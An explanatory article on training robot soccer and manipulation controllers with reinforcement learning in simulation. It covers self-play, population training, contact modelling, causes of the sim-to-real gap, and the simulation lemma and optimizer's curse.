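# Robots that learn soccer and object handling in simulation: transfer to hardware and safety

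## What does it mean to learn a skill in simulation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. Roboticists use it to build controllers for walking, playing soccer and turning objects in a robot hand. These movements are hard to write down as rules because the right command for each motor depends on how the body is moving at that instant. Most of the trial and error takes place in a physics simulator, a program that computes how a robot and the things around it would move. Researchers then load the finished controller onto a physical robot.

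Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues used this method to train a small humanoid robot to play one-against-one soccer (*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorised joints.

### Observation, action and reward

Forty times a second, the OP3's computer assembles an observation, a list of numbers that covers the joint angles, the acceleration and rotation of the torso, the direction of gravity, and the positions of the ball, the opponent and the goals. The computer feeds this list to the policy, the learned function that turns observations into motor commands. Here the policy is a neural network with three hidden layers. It outputs an action, which is a target angle for each of the 20 joints, and a simple feedback controller drives each motor towards its target. More precisely,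 the network outputs a mean and a spread for each joint, and during training the program draws the command at random from the bell curve they define. This randomness produces small variations in movement, some of which work better.

Training adds the reward, the number that the designer's formula assigns to each moment of behaviour: so much for a goal, so much off for lying on the ground. The agent (the policy together with its learning procedure) does not maximise the reward of the moment. It maximises the return, a sum over all future rewards in which distant ones count for less:

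return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Since chance affects both the robot and its surroundings, training aims for the highest average return. Haarnoja and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At 40 steps a second, a goal scored one second from now counts for about 67% as much as a goal scored now (0.99⁴⁰), and one scored ten seconds from now counts for less than 2%.

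The simulator tracks the full state, which includes the friction of the floor and everything else that affects what happens next. The policy receives only part of this information, called an observation. Researchers call this partial observability. A single reading from noisy, delayed sensors can be misleading, so the OP3's policy received the last five readings from its body sensors together, covering an eighth of a second. The policy also could not observe the opponent's habits. This mattered in the later part of training, when the agent played earlier copies of itself, a method known as self-play.

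### How an actor and a critic improve together

A goal may come hundreds of steps after the footwork that made it possible, and the score alone does not show which steps contributed to it. Most systems in this field address this by training two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the current policy.

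Haarnoja and colleagues trained the policy and the critic in alternation, using an algorithm called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. To update the critic, which comes first, the program adds up the actual rewards from five steps of recorded experience, then adds the critic's discounted prediction for the situation reached at the end. It adjusts the critic's prediction for the starting situation towards this total. Over repeated updates, the effect of a goal on the critic's predictions spreads backwards, a few steps at a time, to the situations that led to it.

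Then comes the actor. For each recorded state the program samples 20 possible actions, asks for the critic's estimate Q of each, and reweights them:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(Q / η)

The constant η sets how strongly the program favours actions with higher estimates. If η were 10 and one action's estimate were 10 points above another's, its probability relative to the other's would be multiplied by about 2.7. Further training moves the actor towards the reweighted probabilities. A cap keeps each change small, because the critic's estimates describe the current policy and become less reliable as the policy changes. The program then updates the critic again and repeats the cycle for millions of rounds or more.

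By the end of training, the critic's predictions roughly distinguish good positions from bad ones. When Haarnoja and colleagues plotted them, the values were high where the ball was rolling towards the goal or staying near the robot, and much lower where the opponent stood between the ball and the goal. The reward had no term for blocked shots, so the critic learned these lower values from the fact that goals followed less often.

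Small errors in accounting for future reward can noticeably reduce performance. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot with a different actor-critic method, proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from fresh experience. Each simulated robot restarted after a fall or after 20 seconds, whichever came first. The critic can predict a fall from its observations, but they contain no information about the time limit, so it wrongly learns that rewards may stop at any moment. Adding the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed each time-out raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20%.

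### What the simulator computes

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical simulator into three routines. Rigid-body dynamics calculates how the robot's linked parts would accelerate under gravity and the motors' forces if they touched nothing. Collision detection finds the surfaces that touch or nearly touch, the distance between them, and the direction in which they would push each other apart. Contact dynamics calculates the forces between those surfaces and their effect on the motion.

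The parts meet in one equation of motion. In MuJoCo's *Computation*, the manual chapter on the engine behind the OP3 work, it reads:

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f

M is the robot's inertia and v̇ is the acceleration of its joints. The term c combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, τ is the force applied by the motors and other known sources, and f is the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into forces on the joints. Once f is known, the simulator solves for the acceleration, multiplies it by a short time step to update the velocity, and multiplies the new velocity by the same time step to update the position. Rudin and colleagues used steps of 0.005 seconds, with four steps for each decision by the policy.

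Finding the contact forces f is the hard part because they depend on the motion and the motion depends on them. Two rules narrow the answer. First, solid surfaces can push on each other but not pull, and they can push only when they touch. Second, friction cannot exceed the force pressing the surfaces together multiplied by a fixed number, the friction coefficient. The surfaces stick when friction is below that limit and may slide when it reaches the limit. For example, an OP3 balanced on one foot presses on the floor with about 34 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the foot slips if holding it in place would take more than 17 newtons of friction.

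No robot simulator models the atoms that cause these effects, and most also simplify the rules. MuJoCo lets bodies sink slightly into each other. Its developers argue that this is closer to real materials than perfectly hard contact. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* replaces the round cone of permitted friction forces with a pyramid. According to *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), some common approximations severely widen the reality gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot.

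### Why thousands of robots can practise at once

Simulating many robots of the same type means doing the same arithmetic on different numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) are built to do. In *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a training framework built on a GPU version of MuJoCo, a single data object holds the states of all the simulated worlds, and one instruction advances them together. In each cycle, the framework applies the actions, advances the physics, checks which robots have fallen or run out of time, computes the rewards, resets the robots that need it, and assembles the next observations, always in that order.

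Keeping the whole cycle of simulation and training on one chip is as important as the number of simulated worlds. Older set-ups ran the simulation on ordinary processors and trained the network on a GPU, and Rudin and colleagues note that moving data between the two can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own processing. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described humanoids, simulated on a GPU, that learned to run in under 20 minutes on one machine. *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports that GPU simulation became common practice after its predecessor, the 2021 simulator Isaac Gym, cut training times for complex tasks from days to hours.

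If 4,096 simulated robots each move at real-time speed, together they collect about 68 minutes of experience every second and more than eleven years every day.

The walking experiment of Rudin and colleagues came fairly close to this rate. Their program ran 4,096 robots for 24 steps at a time, updated the networks, and repeated the cycle 1,500 times. At 50 steps a second, this adds up to about 34 days of walking, and it took less than 20 minutes, including network updates. Each robot walked for only 12 minutes, so the speed came from simulating thousands of robots at once, while time hardly ran faster for any one of them.

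Adding more simulated robots helps only up to a point. When the amount of data per update is fixed, using more robots means collecting a shorter stretch of movement from each one, and learning suffered when those stretches fell below about half a second. For this task, between 2,048 and 4,096 robots worked best.

### Why training starts there

The OP3 agent's basic soccer skill took 580 days of simulated play, which Haarnoja and colleagues completed in 158 hours by running copies in parallel. A physical OP3 plays for five to ten minutes on a battery charge, so the same practice on one robot would take at least 83,000 charges. The robot would not last that long. On real robots, hip joints worked loose, position sensors drifted, and violent kicks broke gears in the knees. A fall in simulation does no damage, and a reset is instant because it only overwrites numbers in memory. On a real pitch,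 somebody has to pick up the robot and fetch the ball.

The simulator also holds the true state, including the positions of the ball and the players, which took 14 motion-capture cameras to locate on the real pitch. It also provides quantities that would be awkward to measure on the robot, such as the peak forces on a knee, and the reward can use all of this information. The critic can receive information that the actor lacks. For a version of the soccer agent that sees through a camera, Haarnoja and colleagues gave the actor images and the critic exact positions. The robot doesn't need those exact positions after training, because it then uses only the actor.

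Some groups have trained legged robots directly on hardware, and Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to better performance. However, robots trained this way have so far learned only a narrow range of behaviours, for the reasons above. Haarnoja and colleagues instead used zero-shot transfer, running the policy trained in simulation on the physical robot without further training.

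### How much of the skill comes from people

Writers describing this research often say that a robot "taught itself". How true that is depends on what its designers supplied, and it helps to distinguish four degrees of human input.

The least people can supply is a task reward. Haarnoja and colleagues tried this by rewarding their agents only for scoring goals and penalising them only for conceding them. The agents never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg, which earned the reward but barely resembled soccer.

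Shaped rewards add points for intermediate progress, so the robot can start learning before it happens to score a goal. The OP3's reward included a small term for forward speed. At half a metre per second, this term added about 2 points a second, compared with 1,000 for a goal, yet the soccer skill did not develop at all when the researchers removed it. A second term, for speed towards the ball, made the same skill develop faster but end up slightly worse. Rudin and colleagues used nine weighted terms for their walking robot, including one that rewarded longer steps because they looked better. Early policies still often dragged a leg or held the body oddly high or low until the researchers retuned the weights.

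A designer can also specify parts of the movement itself. To train an agent to get up off the floor, Haarnoja and colleagues took three key poses from the robot's existing scripted routine for rising from its front, and three more for rising from its back. They rewarded the agent for matching these poses as it rose and let it find the motion between them. A motion prior, which is a model of natural movement learned from recordings, guides movement more broadly. It influences how a policy moves but not what it achieves.

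When a robot learns by copying demonstrations, people supply the whole behaviour. In one example task from Zakka and colleagues, a humanoid must follow a recorded motion clip and is penalised whenever its position, posture or speed departs from the recording. A person can also give demonstrations by steering the robot, and *Isaac Lab* includes tools for recording these through virtual-reality headsets.

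In practice, projects mix these degrees, so a robot trained without demonstrations usually still depends on human knowledge. The OP3 agent copied no recorded match, but its designers chose the key poses, limited the range of each joint by hand, decided when the agent should use its getting-up skill and when its soccer skill, and searched extensively for the reward weights. Haarnoja and colleagues list this reliance on domain knowledge as a limitation of their work, and warn that good key poses may be difficult or impractical to choose for more dynamic robots.

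## How do simulated players learn soccer by playing each other?

A hand-built task has a fixed difficulty, so a beginner may never succeed at it and an expert learns nothing from repeating it. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opposition improves along with it and designers don't need to build a series of harder tasks. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Go, which has simple rules but requires extremely complex strategies because the difficulty comes from the opponent. The paper applies the same idea to simulated bodies that have to balance, run and kick. Later researchers extended it to soccer teams, and others used self-play to train the physical OP3 robot.

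### Sumo and penalty kicks

Bansal and colleagues built four one-against-one games in MuJoCo for two kinds of body, a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints and a humanoid with 17. In sumo, two agents in a round arena each try to knock the other down or push it out. The winner receives 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. Both lose 1,000 in a draw, so they gain nothing by avoiding the fight.

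Kick-and-defend is a penalty shoot-out. The kicker has to put a ball through a goal six units wide, and the defender has to stay within three units of the goal. Whoever succeeds gains 1,000 points and the other loses 1,000. A successful defender earns 500 more for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing. The researchers added these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic. Because the roles differ, the kicker and defender have separate policies, which improve against each other.

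An untrained humanoid cannot stand, so it will almost never kick a ball past a defender by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a shaped reward for basic movement and then phased it out:

rₜ = αₜ sₜ + (1 − αₜ) · 1[t = T] · R

Here sₜ is the exploration reward the agent receives at each step, R is the result of the game, and 1[t = T] equals 1 at the final step T and 0 before it. For a sumo humanoid, sₜ is 5 points for keeping its body above a set height (or minus 5 for failing to), minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impacts. The weight α falls linearly to 0 over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in kick-and-defend. When α is 0.5, a win earns 500 points and standing earns half its original reward. Once α reaches 0, the agent is rewarded only for the result. The exploration reward was typically active for 10 to 15% of training.

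To test whether phasing out the exploration reward mattered, the researchers trained other agents that kept it throughout, on top of the reward for winning. These agents lost clearly to the ones whose exploration reward was phased out. In sumo they only stood and moved towards the centre. The defender stayed upright without learning to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which a properly trained defender easily stopped.

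The simulated players learned several skills that the reward did not describe. Sumo humanoids adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right just before shooting, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as a feint. Defenders responded to the movement and blocked with their arms and legs. In a third game, where one humanoid has to stop another from crossing the arena, the blocker raised a hand and the runner eventually learned to duck. The evidence for these skills is video, with no count of how often they occurred. Training runs that began from different random numbers often produced different behaviour.

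The researchers tested balance by exposing a sumo agent to simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training, and comparing it with an agent that had only learned to walk. At the weakest force, the sumo agent lasted an average of 372 steps before falling or leaving the arena, while the walker lasted 179. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 steps for the sumo agent and 95 for the walker.

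### When the opponent keeps changing

An agent that learns by self-play trains against an opponent that keeps changing. A tactic that used to win may start to lose because the opponent has learned to counter it, and the critic's predictions, which came from games against the old opponent, are then out of date. One side can also become much stronger than the other. When Bansal and colleagues trained two simulated ants to race across an arena, each always facing the other's latest version, one ant became better early in training and the other never recovered. An agent that loses every game receives nearly the same reward whatever it does, so it has little to learn from.

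Their solution was an opponent pool, a store of older versions from which the program picks an opponent for each game. It picks at random between versions δv and v, where v is the number of the latest version. With δ = 1 the agent always meets the latest version, and with δ = 0 it may meet any version since the start of training. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents with four values of δ and played them against each other. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. The rates are low overall because of draws.

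| Opponents in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth of versions (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Newest half of versions (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| All versions (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the opponent's latest version worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best pool of opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because very early humanoids fall over within a few steps and are useless as opponents, while even an ant that moves at random is hard to beat in a small arena.

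Varied opponents also helped in an experiment with the table-top game Klask. *KlaskTron* (2026) reports that training only against the best opponent was unstable because it offered too little variety. Choosing old versions at random worked, and so did favouring recent ones by making each saved version 10% less likely to be chosen than the next newer one.

### A population of players

Playing in a team also makes learning harder, because a goal rewards both teammates, even if one did nothing useful. If one player learns faster, its partner may stop exploring to avoid getting in the way. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) studied this in two-a-side soccer. Each player had a very simple body, a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It could accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicked by spinning so that an arm hit the ball. Players passed through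 each other, so there were no fouls.

The researchers used population-based training, which trains many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. Their population had 32 agents. For each match the program drew four at random, so agents had to cope with changing partners as well as changing opponents. After the match it updated each agent's Elo rating, a measure of strength devised for chess. The ratings r of two agents i and j give a predicted win rate for i:

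predicted win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

From time to time the program compared an agent with another member of the population. If the agent's predicted win rate was below 47% (about 21 points behind), the program gave it a copy of the other agent's networks. The agent also copied each of the other's training settings with probability one half, and the program occasionally changed a setting at random. Waiting periods between replacements kept the population from turning into copies of one agent too early.

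The settings included the weights of four rewards, which were for scoring, conceding, the player's speed towards the ball, and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. None rewarded passing. Each reward could also have its own discount factor. Ratings depended only on match results, so the process favoured weights that led to wins. The weight for running towards the ball soon fell. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to zero at first and grew again later, as the agents learned to attack and then to defend.

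At first both teammates chased the ball, but later they spread out. The overall frequency of passes stayed about the same, but passes longer than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. Liu and colleagues also tested a player with the ball when two opponents stood in front of it and a teammate stood to its left or right. After 5 billion training steps, the player dribbled forward wherever its teammate stood. After 80 billion, it tried to pass to the teammate, who in one example passed the ball back.

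### Cycles and familiar opponents

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes a version that beats the previous one will also beat all earlier versions. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If an agent always plays rock, its successor learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock, so each version beats the last without any overall progress. In experiments on such a game, *NeuPL* (2022) found that plain self-play repeated this cycle indefinitely. Fictitious play counters the problem by training each new version against the average of all previous players, so it cannot succeed by beating only the latest one.

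Soccer can produce cycles as well. Liu and colleagues ran a million matches among ten trained teams and found three that formed a loop. A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Counting draws overstates each advantage, but the loop still conflicts with a simple ranking. Elo ratings ranked B first and A fifth, and predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time. The researchers therefore judged new teams by their goal difference against all three, using weights that did not change if the tournament contained several near-identical teams.

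Even without a cycle, an agent can learn to play well only against the opponents it trains with. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, policies that did well against their training partners failed against opponents from another training run. They then trained three sumo policies together, each facing current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid policy from this group performed significantly better than the best of three trained separately. For the ant there was little difference, perhaps because separate runs produced similar policies anyway.

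Liu and colleagues found signs of the same problem in soccer. Adding memory to the critic helped considerably, but adding it to the policy as well seemed to hurt results against the three outside teams. They suspect that policies with memory adapted too closely to how their own population played. One team with such a policy had the highest rating in a tournament among the newly trained teams but had mixed results against the outside teams.

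### Humanoid teams in three stages

The spherical players avoided most of the difficulty of moving a body. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues replaced them with humanoids that had 56 controllable joints and could collide with one another. Goals alone would again have been too rare to learn from, so the researchers divided training into three stages.

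In the first stage, the researchers took about an hour and 45 minutes of motion capture of people acting out football scenes, cut it into clips of four to eight seconds, and trained a separate policy to imitate each clip. They then trained one network, the motor module, to reproduce what all these policies did. It receives the state of the body and 60 numbers that describe the next movement, and it outputs commands for the 56 joints. The recordings did not track the ball, so this stage taught natural movement but not ball control. The researchers kept the module fixed in the later stages, when the agents learned which 60 numbers to send it, so even the agents' random attempts looked like human movement.

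The second stage had four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant point. For each drill, the researchers trained a population of agents, selected the best one, and trained a new network to imitate it without seeing the target. The dribbling network, for example, learned to keep the ball close without heading for a particular destination.

In the third stage, a population of 16 agents played full two-a-side matches. The reward combined goals, the two simple speed terms from the earlier study, and a penalty for behaviour that resembled none of the four drills. Players could switch between drill styles with little penalty. Training took six weeks and 80 billion steps of 0.03 seconds each, equivalent to about 76 years of play.

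Liu and colleagues measured teamwork in matches against 13 agents that had taken no part in training:

- Division of labour is the share of time in which exactly one teammate is within two metres of the ball. It fell during the first day of training, when both players crowded round the ball, and later rose above 0.85.
- By the end, 6% of touches were passes of at least five metres, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than ten.
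- A measure from the analysis of human football, off-ball scoring opportunity, is high when the receiver of a pass has moved to a place from which a goal is likely. It rose significantly.
- To see what influenced a player's decisions, the researchers moved one object in the scene and recorded how much the policy's output changed. After five hours of training the ball had 40 times as much influence as the teammate, and by the end less than five times as much.

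In a staged passing situation, the player with the ball kicked towards its teammate's side 60% of the time. A player that ignored its teammate would do so about half the time, so this is only moderate evidence of deliberate passing. The match statistics are stronger evidence of teamwork.

The players depended on the earlier stages of training, as tests that left out parts of it showed. Without the drills, players in two of three runs rolled across the pitch instead of running, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. Without the speed rewards, they scored goals but could not get up after a fall. The researchers also tried rewarding teamwork directly, by adding rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out. The resulting teams were weaker overall and moved the ball towards the goal about 30% more slowly. Competition produced better teamwork than these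 rewards did, but only after the players had learned to move from human recordings and designed drills.

Liu and colleagues state that their results were not suitable for direct transfer to robots. The simulated players received the exact position of the ball, and their bodies had no signal delays and never tired.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still studying simulated team soccer. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) compares learning algorithms on teams of four simulated NAO humanoids. *R2D-RL* (2026) provides a training environment based on the two-dimensional league of RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition. Related papers study one-on-one contests. *RoboStriker* (2026) trains simulated humanoid boxers with a form of fictitious self-play, and *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in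 Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (2026) examines when a kicker's whole-body movement rules out one of its tactical options.

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained four-legged players to play one against one and two against one. They first trained walking, dribbling and kicking as separate skills. Another policy then chose a skill and a direction five times a second. Against a stationary opponent, the combined system won 98.3% of games, while a single policy that controlled the joints directly won 37.5%.

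In the competitive stage, the researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn, so each side's opponents stayed fixed while it learned. The first defenders moved at random or chased the ball. Each side trained until its score reached a threshold, which was 0.8 in the one-against-one game. The score was the share of games won plus half the share drawn. The side's current policy then joined the pool of opponents, and the other side began to train.

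Attackers learned to bounce the ball off a wall into the goal, and defenders learned to move early to intercept the rebound. In the two-against-one game, one attacker blocked the defender's path while its teammate prepared a pass. Su and colleagues had supplied a skill for stopping an incoming ball, but the players stopped using it because turning to receive the ball took too long.

Even with the pool, the attackers did better in some situations than in others. Against a scripted defender that only chased the ball, the final pair won 89.2% of games from starting positions used in training. They won 81.9% when the defender started in a larger area, and 68.9% when the attackers did. Because the defender was so simple, these results are also weak evidence of how the pair would do against skilled opponents they had never met. Su and colleagues nevertheless ran the trained policies on physical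 robots without further training.

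## Why does a policy that works in simulation fail on a robot?

A policy trained in simulation learns only from the simulator's version of the world. On a real robot, the same command can produce a different movement, and the sensors can report the same movement differently. The policy then has to act in situations that were rare or absent in training, where its commands may be poor.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen causes of such failures. It treats the difference between simulation and reality separately from the change in a policy's score when the policy moves from one to the other. A large difference may lower the score only slightly if the policy tolerates it, so transfer does not require a perfect simulator.

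How a robot fails gives some clue to the cause. According to *Physical AI* (2026), errors in the simulated physics show up as overshooting, sluggish movement, or unexpected slipping and jamming. Errors in the simulated sensors make a robot carry out a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Sometimes the scoring is wrong. For example, a simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. Engineers can look for physics errors by replaying the same commands in simulation and on the robot and comparing the movements.

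### Contact and friction

Contact forces are a major source of error. Real materials deform under pressure, and the friction between them changes with sliding speed. To save computing time, simulators usually apply forces at a few points and use a fixed friction coefficient. They also replace detailed shapes with simpler ones, such as groups of spheres. They check for collisions only at each time step, so with steps of 0.005 seconds, a ball moving at 8 metres per second travels 4 cm between checks. Aljalbout and colleagues note that these shortcuts can produce internal forces that do not exist in reality, unstable grasps and unrealistic motion.

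Poor contact models can also keep a policy from learning something useful. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, notes that most simulators leave out soft materials and varying friction. Policies trained in them therefore make poor use of touch.

*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently soccer skills can transfer from simulation to a robot. Its single policy, SoccerBot, handles moving, dribbling, kicking and trapping (stopping an incoming ball) on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. A motion prior built from about 2.5 hours of human soccer recordings keeps the movements natural, and motion-capture cameras supply the ball's position. The researchers ran the policy on the robot without further training and tested each skill in 20 trials.

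| Skill | Measure | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Speed error | 19.14% | 21.53% |
| Moving | Direction error | 5.85° | 13.74° |
| Dribbling | Speed error | 8.55% | 30.17% |
| Dribbling | Direction error | 3.77° | 16.49° |
| Dribbling | Time to respond to a new command | 1.21 s | 2.37 s |
| Trapping | Time to stop the ball | 0.78 s | 1.84 s |
| Trapping | Distance the ball travels after contact | 0.31 m | 1.07 m |
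| Kicking | Speed error | 8.12% | 47.38% |
| Kicking | Direction error | 4.09° | 10.41° |

When the robot moved without a ball, its speed error hardly changed, but the speed errors for dribbling and kicking grew several times over. This suggests that contact between the foot and the ball caused much of the problem. Contact was not the only cause, because the robot's direction error more than doubled even without a ball.

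To find the cause, Shao and colleagues measured how the real ball behaved on the test floor. In 20 drops, it rebounded at an average of 0.654 times its impact speed, well inside the range of 0.45 to 0.85 used in training. As it rolled, it slowed by 0.100 metres per second every second, which was also inside the simulated range of 0.097 to 0.167 but close to the lower end.

Shao and colleagues suggest that simulating the ball as rigid may account for part of the gap between simulation and the robot. A real inflated ball flattens against the foot and springs back, which changes how long the foot and ball touch, how the force rises and falls, and how fast the ball leaves. On the robot, kicks sent the ball off faster than commanded, which fits this explanation. The researchers reached it by ruling out other causes, and did not measure the impact or train with a deformable ball.

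The gap looks much smaller in the kicking success rates, which averaged 85.6% in simulation and 82.5% on the robot across four conditions. However, a simulated kick had to meet limits on speed and direction and leave the robot standing, while a kick by the real robot only had to meet the direction limit. The comparison therefore leaves out speed, which transferred worst.

### Motors, gears and delay

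A typical simulated motor produces the commanded force at once. A real motor takes time to build up force, and its gears have backlash, a small amount of play between the teeth, so when the motor reverses, it turns slightly before the joint moves. Very small commands may produce no movement. The links between the joints also bend and vibrate under load, although most simulators treat them as rigid.

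The policy's command passes through other controllers before it reaches the motor. Manufacturers often build in filters, limits on how fast a command may change, and caps on current and voltage. They seldom give users access to this software, so researchers may not know exactly what to simulate. Some robots also have virtual walls they may not cross, or slow to a stop when messages go missing. These mechanisms protect the robot, but a policy trained without them may react badly to them.

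Delay accumulates along the whole path from sensor to motor. If the total is 50 milliseconds, a ball rolling at 2 metres per second has moved 10 cm from where the policy last observed it. Delay also affects balance, because a robot tipping forward has tipped further by the time the correction arrives. The correction may then continue after the body has started to swing back, which can make the robot rock.

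A robot's motors can respond later than its simulation assumes. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, modelled on a popular simulated ant, and a matching MuJoCo simulation. In tests with repeated movements, the cheaper of two motor types responded one time step late, a delay that the simulation did not yet include. When the robot learned directly on hardware, the results also depended on which computer ran the learning program. A slower computer lengthens the time between reading the sensors and sending a command, and the usual software for simulated training has no setting for this.

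### Sensor noise, wear and battery charge

Many simulators imitate sensor noise by adding an independent random error of the same typical size to each reading. Real errors depend on temperature, movement and the surfaces around the robot, and consecutive errors are often similar. This similarity matters when a policy combines several readings, as the OP3's did. Averaging five readings reduces the typical error by more than half if the errors are independent, but not at all if the sensor has drifted and all five readings are wrong by the same amount. Training only with independent errors doesn't teach a policy to distinguish these cases.

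The robot's body also changes. Wear loosens gears and changes the stiffness of parts, and heat affects motors and sensors. While learning on hardware, the Open Ant robot gradually wore holes in its feet, and Lupu and colleagues gave it rubbery printed "socks". Its steps also ground dust from the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction. Lupu and colleagues had measured a friction coefficient of 0.6 by tilting a plate of the same material, but a value measured on a clean floor becomes less accurate as dust builds up.

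A robot's motors can overheat and shut down, whereas a simulated motor with no model of temperature would keep running. The cheaper version of the Open Ant needs about 0.54 newton-metres of torque (turning force) at each knee when it stands on two legs, almost twice the 0.28 that its motors can sustain. In a stress test under heavy load, one of those motors reached 72°C after about half an hour and shut down.

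The force a motor can produce depends on the battery's voltage, which falls as the battery empties. The voltage also dips briefly when the motors draw a lot of current, which is when a robot needs the most force. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators rarely include batteries because battery behaviour also depends on temperature, age and past use. A jump or fast recovery step that works in simulation may therefore be too weak on the robot, especially late in a session. The Open Ant avoids this problem because it draws its power from a wall socket.

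### How small errors add up

Many of these errors are tiny at any one step. A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much difference they can make over time. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out its assumptions:

- The same policy runs in two worlds with the same states, actions and discount factor γ.
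- The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, both worlds use the same reward formula.
- In every state, the two worlds' probabilities for the next state differ by at most ε.

The difference ε is measurable as total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any one event. An ε of 0.001 means that no outcome of the next step is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier in one world than in the other. If V is the policy's expected return, the lemma states:

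|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γ ε / (1 − γ)²

If γ is 0.99, as in the OP3 work, the highest possible return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If ε is 0.001, the lemma's upper bound on the error is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9, or 9.9% of that return.

The square in the formula comes from two effects. First, at each step there is at most a 0.001 chance that the real robot ends up somewhere the simulator would not have put it. It can then lose all the reward still to come, which is at most 100, so each step adds up to 0.1 to the expected loss. Second, these losses add up over all future steps, with later ones discounted, which multiplies 0.1 by 99 for a total of at most 9.9. An error in the reward formula does much less damage because it does not change where the robot goes. If the rewards differed by 0.001 at every step, the return would change by at most 0.1.

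The formula slightly overstates the possible loss, since a robot that has lost all its future reward cannot lose it again. Lobel and Parr corrected for this and obtained a limit of about 9.0 in the same case. They also used a two-state example to prove that no lower limit is possible. In robot terms, the simulated version stays upright forever and earns 1 point per step. The real one has a 0.001 chance per step of falling and never getting up, after which it earns nothing. Their returns are 100 and about 91. At 40 steps a second, the real robot would stay upright for an average of 25 seconds.

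The correction matters more when the simulator is worse. With an ε of 0.01, the original formula allows an error of 99 out of 100, which is almost uninformative, while the corrected one allows about 50.

The lemma cannot serve as a safety certificate for a real robot, because its third assumption covers every state and is too strict for continuous movement. If a simulator predicts one exact joint angle and the real joint always stops a hundredth of a degree away, the total variation between the simulated and real outcome distributions is 1, the largest possible value, even though the error may be harmless. For such cases, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, recommend measures that account for how far apart the outcomes are. The lemma also describes the worst case, so a policy that corrects small disturbances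 may lose far less.

### Why optimisation makes errors worse

The lemma compares one policy's performance in the simulator and in the real world, but training searches many policies for the one with the highest simulator score. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the limit for a single policy, or about 18 points in the example above. The limit doubles because the simulator score may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

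Searching for the policy with the highest simulated score tends to favour policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 policies would all earn 50 points on the robot. The simulator's scores are right on average, but each has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 1,000 scores will then be about 66 on average, which is 16 points too high, and the policy that earned it will be no better than the rest.

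*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. In its example, quoted on the web page *Optimizer's curse*, the best-looking of three equally good options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2.

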